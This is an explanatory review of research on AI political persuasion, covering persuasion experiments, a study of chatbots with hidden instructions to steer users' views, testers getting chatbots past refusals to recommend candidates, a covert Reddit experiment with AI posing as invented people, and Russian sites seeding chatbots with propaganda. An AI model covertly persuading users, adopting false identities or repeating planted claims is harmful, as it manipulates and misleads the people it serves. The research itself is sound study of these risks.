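The AI's instructions to argue from facts came from the study of persuasive techniques that encouraged Stafford. In that study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the listener.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* included 42,357 different people, according to its methods section. The abstract gives 76,977 participants, but that number counts responses, and many people took part in more than one of the three experiments. The sample is still very large, and repeated participation does not by itself make the averages wrong.

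Language models persuaded people more through a conversation than through a single message. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than that. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation moved it 3.6 points more.

The other gains, in points on the same 0 to 100 scale, were as follows.

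| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply, for freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The study's best-known results are relative increases in persuasiveness of up to 51 per cent from post-training and up to 27 per cent from prompting. The 27 per cent increase was from 8.3 points, when the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, to 10.6 points, when they told it to use facts and evidence. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues brought up to GPT-4o's level also became roughly 50 per cent more persuasive, but gained only 3 points.

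The small gain from personal information is surprising because many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each voter. The researchers gave the models, or the second model that picked replies, the listener's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, party and education. No version added more than 1 point. By contrast, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an earlier debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but clearly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about the other person. The *Science* study is much larger and covers more models and issues, so it is the better guide to the average effect.

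The 0.4 points measure how much a profile of the listener adds to a conversation in which the chatbot can already read and answer what the listener types. Every chatbot in the study could do this, with or without a profile, so the result does not show that responding to the individual is useless.

The researchers also tested techniques that human campaigners use. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing. In moral reframing, the persuader ties the position to values the listener already holds. Language models using these two techniques did worse than models with no particular strategy. People may find listening and sympathy less convincing from a machine, so this result is weak evidence that the techniques fail when humans use them. But it is consistent with the later contests, in which human persuaders who relied on stories, values or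 listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

Conversations with higher information density were again more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of additional effect. When the researchers instructed a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. They estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in effect between the conditions they tested, and 75 per cent among the models that AI companies had post-trained.

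### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An AI system with web access checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller sample.

The share of accurate claims fell when researchers told models to use more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 78 per cent under other instructions and 62 per cent under this one. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Post-training could also reduce accuracy. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

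To see how far a determined user could go, the researchers picked out the combinations of model, training and instructions that they predicted would persuade best. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. That works out at roughly

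22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 7 false claims per conversation, against 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 1

People who talked to the most persuasive chatbots received about seven times as many false statements and more than three times as many true ones.

The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion. Telling one large model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that keeps making factual claims runs out of accurate ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is less reassuring, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion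 in the later contests.

The loss of accuracy is common but not universal. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it about 5 percentage points more accurate and left its persuasiveness unchanged. In the later contests, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding whether to spend money on a chatbot would want to know how it compares with video advertisements, the probable alternative. In the 2025 study that estimated the cost per persuaded voter, chatbots only matched campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 Americans.

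In an August 2025 experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued for the same position, and a third group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. All four models tested were more persuasive than the advertisement.

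A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is less reliable because the advertisement failed to load and participants saw a blank page. The researchers instead used the advertisement's result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the advertisement moved opinion by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6.

The advertisement on immigration achieved two-thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which would take more than two minutes just to read. A campaign that already has someone's attention for ten minutes would do better with the chatbot, but a chatbot may be no use to a campaign that can expect only 30 seconds.

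Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The table shows the change in the percentage of participants who took the chatbot's side in the second experiment, in November 2025.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
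| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are well within the margin of error, although both also gained slightly in the August experiment. The loss for OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss because GPT-4.1 dropped similarly in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The same instruction can evidently make one company's model more persuasive and another's less persuasive.

To look for reasons, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how much a conversation persuaded people. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and rebutting the listener had the strongest negative one. GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often when its only instruction was to persuade. But the causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is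 likely to suggest calling a representative once the listener has started to agree, and to keep rebutting a listener who resists.

This partly conflicts with the idea that information density drives AI persuasion. However, Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a chatbot cited evidence rather than counting its claims, and they studied two American issues, while Hackenburg's team covered hundreds of British ones. The test with the slowed AI remains the best evidence that volume matters, because the researchers changed the volume themselves. The American results do undermine the simpler advice that a persuader should always tell a chatbot to use more facts.

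### Signatures and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address, which is a little more demanding than changing an answer on a questionnaire. The petitions came from British organisations and covered subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim, and the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

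In September 2025, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. They also gave slightly more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a second experiment, in March 2026, the effect on signing was 19.7 percentage points. The researchers had also changed the chatbots' strategies and some of the petitions, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much AI improved. Altogether, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

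The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the September experiment and 0.18 across the eight in March, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In March, giving people facts about the issue was the weakest of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan specifically when and how to act added 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies added 23.7.

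Comparisons among eight or 15 versions could easily miss a modest correlation, especially since every strategy in March worked fairly well. But the result is more believable because Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. Someone who has always wanted more protection for trees doesn't need evidence about forests before signing, only to be shown the petition and asked.

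Chatbots might therefore help a campaign mobilise its supporters without winning new ones. AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions, but it might not beat professionals at getting people to act. The petition study did not test this, because it had no human persuaders for comparison.

The researchers made that comparison in the fourth contest, for which they recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves, which differs from giving facts about the issue.

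Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap arose mostly because people who donated gave more after talking to the AI; the share who donated was only 6 percentage points higher. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This is evidence against the idea that AI persuades better only because of the information it provides, though participants may have given the AI higher ratings because it had just persuaded them.

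Participants were donating pennies out of money they had received minutes earlier. Canvassers normally work face to face and ask for much larger sums, so the experiment took them out of the setting where they had learned their trade. The effect was also brief. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI group nor the canvasser group donated detectably more than the control group.

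### Anonymous strangers, typing

None of the contests tested speech, and text suited the AI particularly well. If the AI's lead came from writing quickly and at length, much of it might disappear in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people talk at around 150. At that speed, the AI would need about two minutes to say the 294 words it wrote in under a second, and it couldn't talk much faster without losing its listener. However, being seen and heard may not help human persuaders as much as they expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

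Listeners in all four studies were paid, so the results don't show whether people would talk politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unpaid. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of only a single conversation on an issue. Consulting a chatbot every day might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, where 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. But daily users might also stop listening once they had heard all the chatbot's arguments.

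The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, which made the comparison fair but removed most of what gives a public figure influence. A voter who gets a message from a party leader knows where that leader stands and may have trusted her for years. In Zaller's account, this party cue can matter more than the argument. A champion debater typing anonymously has no such advantage. The researchers also cite evidence that messages between friends can be unusually effective.

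Linch distinguishes typical professionals from the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Donald Trump on television. The contests come closest to testing language models against typical professionals, though they also included some exceptional debaters. Clinton's skill depended on being in the room, and Trump's audience knows who is speaking. Harari's prediction covers people like these as well as canvassers, but so far no experiment has compared a chatbot with a leader whom the listeners already knew and trusted.

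## How much do chatbots persuade in ordinary use?

In nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a political question the researchers had chosen. Ordinary users choose their own subjects, and usually want help with something like a recipe or a job application. A company that secretly wanted its chatbot to promote a policy would have to work the argument into these conversations without putting its customers off. Doing this without telling the user is called stealth persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by running their own chatbot with a hidden political aim.

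### An assistant with a hidden aim

The three political scientists built a chatbot that worked much like the commercial ones, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the chatbot and come to trust it.

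In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, as part of the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

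Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional government payment to every person. The researchers chose it to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few people have a settled opinion, and it has had some support in both parties. It also relates to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation. An AI company might plausibly want to promote it, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed incomes as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

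The hidden instructions applied when a conversation touched on a related subject. The chatbot was then to explain what a basic income is and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up. A user who asked which jobs were safe from automation might get a useful answer with a short political aside near the end.

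### Eight weeks against one conversation

The final survey asked three questions about basic income, each answered on a five-point scale. The researchers also treated one of them, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a referendum, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
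| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the imagined referendum (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The 1-point change in the referendum could easily be due to chance. Shorter weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

Poor arguments do not explain the difference. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, Velez and colleagues had the same two models argue openly about basic income. DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. So either the stealth group seldom received the argument, or those who received it seldom accepted it. These explanations correspond to the two stages of Zaller's model, reception and acceptance.

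### Rare openings

The stealth group's chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see a mention of it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the news digest that all users received, and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. This raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60 per cent would have taken another 11 weeks.

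Chatbots would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 per cent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

These figures strengthen the sceptics' argument about attention where it had looked weakest, which was for companies that already have an audience through a popular chatbot. Users are paying attention to their own concerns, which seldom include the subject the company wants to discuss. Grok got around this in May 2025 by bringing up South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and people noticed within hours.

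### Weak mentions

If rare exposure were the whole explanation, the people who did meet the argument should have moved about as far as the overt group. Velez and colleagues estimated how far they moved. A mention did not always amount to an argument, since the chatbot often conceded the benefits of a basic income before expressing doubts about it. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Assuming that the instructions had no effect on anyone who never had such a conversation, the effect on those who did was

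0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The researchers' more precise figure is 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Rare exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weak effect on exposed people for a factor of about five.

A brief aside contains much less about a subject than a conversation devoted to it. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones. If information density makes chatbots persuasive, two sentences should have little effect.

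Timing also made the overt conversation look more persuasive, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while someone in the stealth group might have read the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of reading the argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, since people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. The researchers had planned a second follow-up four weeks later, which would have shown how fast the overt effect faded, but they dropped it because the stealth effect was so small.

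In an earlier test on the same platform, during the introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The hidden instructions moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.21 after three weeks, still three times the 0.068, so fading probably explains only part of the gap.

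The social media test also shows that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its aim. The chatbot concealed its instructions there too, but the researchers had made sure that people talked about the subject.

More exposure did not visibly increase persuasion. The researchers used each person's conversations from the introductory weeks to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. The margin of error on this comparison is about as large as the whole stealth effect, so a few more mentions could still have added a little.

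### What users noticed

Although the instructions were designed to avoid suspicion, the stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). The overt conversation produced much larger differences, of 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations. People in the stealth group were also less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case.

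Velez and colleagues conclude that stealth persuasion can hurt a company commercially by driving users away. The evidence for this is less strong than the evidence that persuasion was weak. The stealth group did not send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks, and it trusted the platform as much as the other groups did. Payment may have kept people using a chatbot they would otherwise have dropped. But everyone had learned on joining that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

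### What a determined company might achieve

The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in several ways. The researchers picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people already have a party to follow.

In other ways it understates what a company could do. The chatbot could raise the subject only once per conversation, and only briefly. It was directed to persuade only through a system prompt. A company could also choose slanted sources for the chatbot to search, or use post-training, which made some models considerably more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. People also had only four weeks to get to know this chatbot before the persuasion began, whereas some users of commercial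 chatbots have relied on them for years.

If a company made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, users would notice more easily, and outsiders could more easily detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly. The company could instead slant the chatbot's answers slightly left or right on every subject, so that it would not have to wait for chances to promote one particular policy. Velez and colleagues argue that this would give outsiders more answers in which to detect the bias. They did not test how persuasive such a general slant would be.

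The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in 1,000 people invited enrolled. Of those in the experiment, 52 per cent were registered Democrats and 16 per cent Republicans. The group had voted more regularly than other registered voters. People who follow politics closely tend to be harder to persuade, so a less engaged group might have changed their views more, if politics had come up at all.

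### How often people raised politics in 2026

Users sometimes bring up politics themselves, which gives a chatbot an opening to persuade them. The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave people a reason to do so, and Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, the midterms came up in 0.7 per cent of conversations.

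Election-related use of Claude rose sharply as the 2026 midterms approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity made up just over 1 per cent of use in the weeks before that year's presidential election.

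Claude's users may not be typical. A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, reported by The Next Web, found that 6 per cent of American adults had used Claude, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT. Other surveys cover chatbot use more broadly, though their questions differ. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in October said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15 per cent of registered voters expected to get political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

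An activity can be a tiny share of conversations and still involve many people. Someone who talks to a chatbot 200 times before an election and asks about the ballot once has consulted it about her vote, even though that is only 0.5 per cent of her conversations. Eight per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. These figures also leave out many people who see AI-written election information without asking an AI for it. Caucus AI predicts that far more voters will see such information in the summaries at the top of Google's search results.

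### Advice in races that few people follow

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people asked for help choosing how to vote far more often in little-known contests, such as ballot measures and judicial elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat, Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values.

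Primaries and ballot measures are also where Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could change votes. A voter who asks a chatbot about a judge she has never heard of has no party cue and little knowledge to help her resist a slanted answer. She also raised the subject herself, so the chatbot does not face the shortage of openings that limited stealth persuasion. The experiment on basic income is therefore weak evidence about her case.

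Companies generally tell their chatbots not to recommend candidates, but users can easily get round the refusals. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of five chatbots on New York races. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. The testers posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, and all five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. When the testers said they were in a hurry and asked again, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates who matched their views. None gave the independent a list, and Google's Gemini refused all three voters.

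A chatbot may influence a voter even when it matches candidates to her stated views rather than pushing its own choice. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a user's existing leaning. The user would then become more confident without learning much. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, called it "a people pleaser".

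### Wrong dates and missing candidates

A chatbot can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, by causing a voter to miss a deadline. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned tests of seven AI services with real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny, 13.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about which day to vote. Claude was wrong or out of date on one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

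Anthropic objected that the testers had gotten some answers through a connection meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it had compared those answers with ones from the ordinary website and found them similar.

*AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI by the American pro-democracy group States United, was more encouraging about accuracy. According to CyberScoop, error rates had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. The difference may partly reflect the choice of services, since Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the other study. But accurate answers could still omit candidates, who then lose a chance to persuade the voter who asked. When testers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, it left candidates out 88.9 per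 cent of the time.

### Campaigns that text back

Campaigns also used their own chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that exchange text messages with voters. A campaign supplies approved material and instructions, and the language model can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used such a system although he wanted to let communities block new data centres and described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He thought the texts could help voters feel listened to.

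A text from a campaign is close to the overt conversation in the basic income experiment, because the voter knows that a campaign wants her vote. The difficulty is getting her to reply. In the case that Huxiu mentioned, 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If the same share answered a campaign's texts, and each of them moved as far as the overt group did in the imagined referendum, the average effect across the campaign's list would be

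73 ÷ 8,000 × 21 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

Even that is probably too high for a race between a Democrat and a Republican, because party loyalty makes people harder to persuade about candidates than about basic income. Texting might do more to get existing supporters to vote, because they are more likely to reply and need less persuading.

### Writing for chatbots

Candidates also tried to change what other companies' chatbots said about them by publishing material in forms that chatbots are likely to find and repeat, which marketers call generative engine optimisation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists put more material online in formats such as bullet points. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned on how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates. The study used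 Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign to suggest how Democrats could adapt.

Johnson's conversation, as NPR reports it, shows why publishing more can help. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT could list several positions taken by the sitting Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found much less from her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told him it had not assumed without evidence that she held standard Democratic views. That was honest, but it left him with more information about one candidate than the other. A detailed page about immigration on Anderson's website might have changed the answer.

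Publishing a clear statement of a candidate's positions is ordinary campaigning and gives voters better information, but the same method also works for people with worse motives. The research organisation ISD has shown that hostile actors can influence chatbots on subjects where authoritative information is sparse, which could include many local races. Bot Mutiny reports that chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources when testers asked about opponents' criticisms of candidates. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

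### Whether chatbots changed votes in the midterms

The figures on the midterms describe what people asked chatbots and what the chatbots replied. They do not show how anyone would have voted without a chatbot. Anthropic's review, published a month after the election, also describes how people used chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which analysed data Anthropic had released, also found that people sought information more than recommendations, and that they sought more information near elections.

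Measuring how chatbots affect votes requires random assignment, because comparing the votes of users and non-users would also capture differences that existed already. In the Caucus AI survey, young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on using chatbots, and these groups would have voted differently from other Americans anyway.

A team at Stanford Impact Labs ran such an experiment in the 2024 election, described in *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The team gave some of 2,474 voters in California and Texas an AI voter guide that drew on non-partisan data, while the others used whatever source they preferred. Those with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely. The chatbot evidently influenced some voters' choices, and improved them by the voters'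 own standards, even though it was not designed to persuade. However, the researchers picked its sources, and voters who consult a commercial chatbot seldom know who wrote the material behind its answer.

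## What have covert campaigns achieved with machine-written text?

A covert campaign, which investigators call an influence operation, hides who is behind its messages, whereas a voter texted by a campaign's chatbot knows which candidate wants her vote. The people running an influence operation can create a false impression of what everyone else believes without having to win an argument.

Suppose 20 residents in an online group are discussing a plan to close their high street, and 8 of them support it. A developer who would profit from the closure adds 12 invented residents who support it too. Readers now see 20 out of 32 people in favour, or 63 per cent, although no real resident has changed their mind. Opponents may conclude that they are in the minority and stop posting. An undecided shopkeeper may assume that so many neighbours must have good reasons. A councillor who reads the group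 to learn what residents want may change his vote, even if the invented posts persuade no residents.

This works only if the 12 accounts seem independent, since 12 neighbours who reached a view separately are better evidence than one developer with 12 accounts. A writer used to have to spend time on every post to make the accounts sound like different people, but a language model can do this with almost no human effort. Most persuasion trials miss this kind of influence because they measure how an argument affects one listener.

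A campaign's volume is how much it publishes, its reach is how many real people see it, and its effect on opinion is how much it changes their views. Volume is fairly easy to count. Investigators often judge reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Category One content stayed within one community on one platform, and that higher categories mean wider exposure. Content that gets into mainstream news outlets counts as Category Four. The scale does not measure whether the content convinced anybody.

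### Undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum had 3.8 million members and that the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI comments. The AI wrote as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

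The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The researchers counted "deltas", which members award to comments that have changed their view. The experiment recorded changes of opinion among people whom nobody had paid to listen, which is very rare for a covert use of AI. The result is fairly close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their contests, where AI moved opinion about 2.7 times as far as ordinary online workers did, although their figure averages shifts on a scale and the Reddit figure counts successful comments.

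The Reddit result is weak evidence about propaganda. People come to this forum to have their views challenged, which few do elsewhere. Some comments described experiences that never happened, so they may have persuaded readers as much through a false identity as through the argument. The researchers also tested individual comments, not whether fake accounts could make a view look like the majority's.

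Nobody outside the team can properly check the figure, because the public reaction ended any plan to publish it. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told members in late April 2025. Many members were furious that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said it was investigating how the team had conducted the research and that the results would not be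 published. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

Even without the data, the episode shows that accounts posting AI-written comments could take part in a well-moderated forum for four months without the moderators discovering the project. But the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. A fully automatic system might have made mistakes that gave it away.

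### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Its operators had started using AI to write articles, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

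The operators may also have hired staff or received more money at about the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output. It is even harder to say whether the site gained influence. As the sceptics argue, publishing more articles does not necessarily attract more readers, and a survey in which researchers give people an article to read cannot show whether the site's readership grew.

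### Propaganda for chatbots to repeat

The Pravda network publishes far more than DCWeekly did. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network's roughly 150 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Pulse-Z cites research by ISD that put the output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The two figures for 2024 differ, since 3.6 million articles a year is almost 10,000 a day.

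Few people seem to read the articles where they first appear. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Through this tactic, known as "LLM grooming", the claims can reach people who would never visit a Pravda site if developers train language models on the articles or chatbots find them through a web search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network on Wikipedia and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

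Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the falsehoods a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

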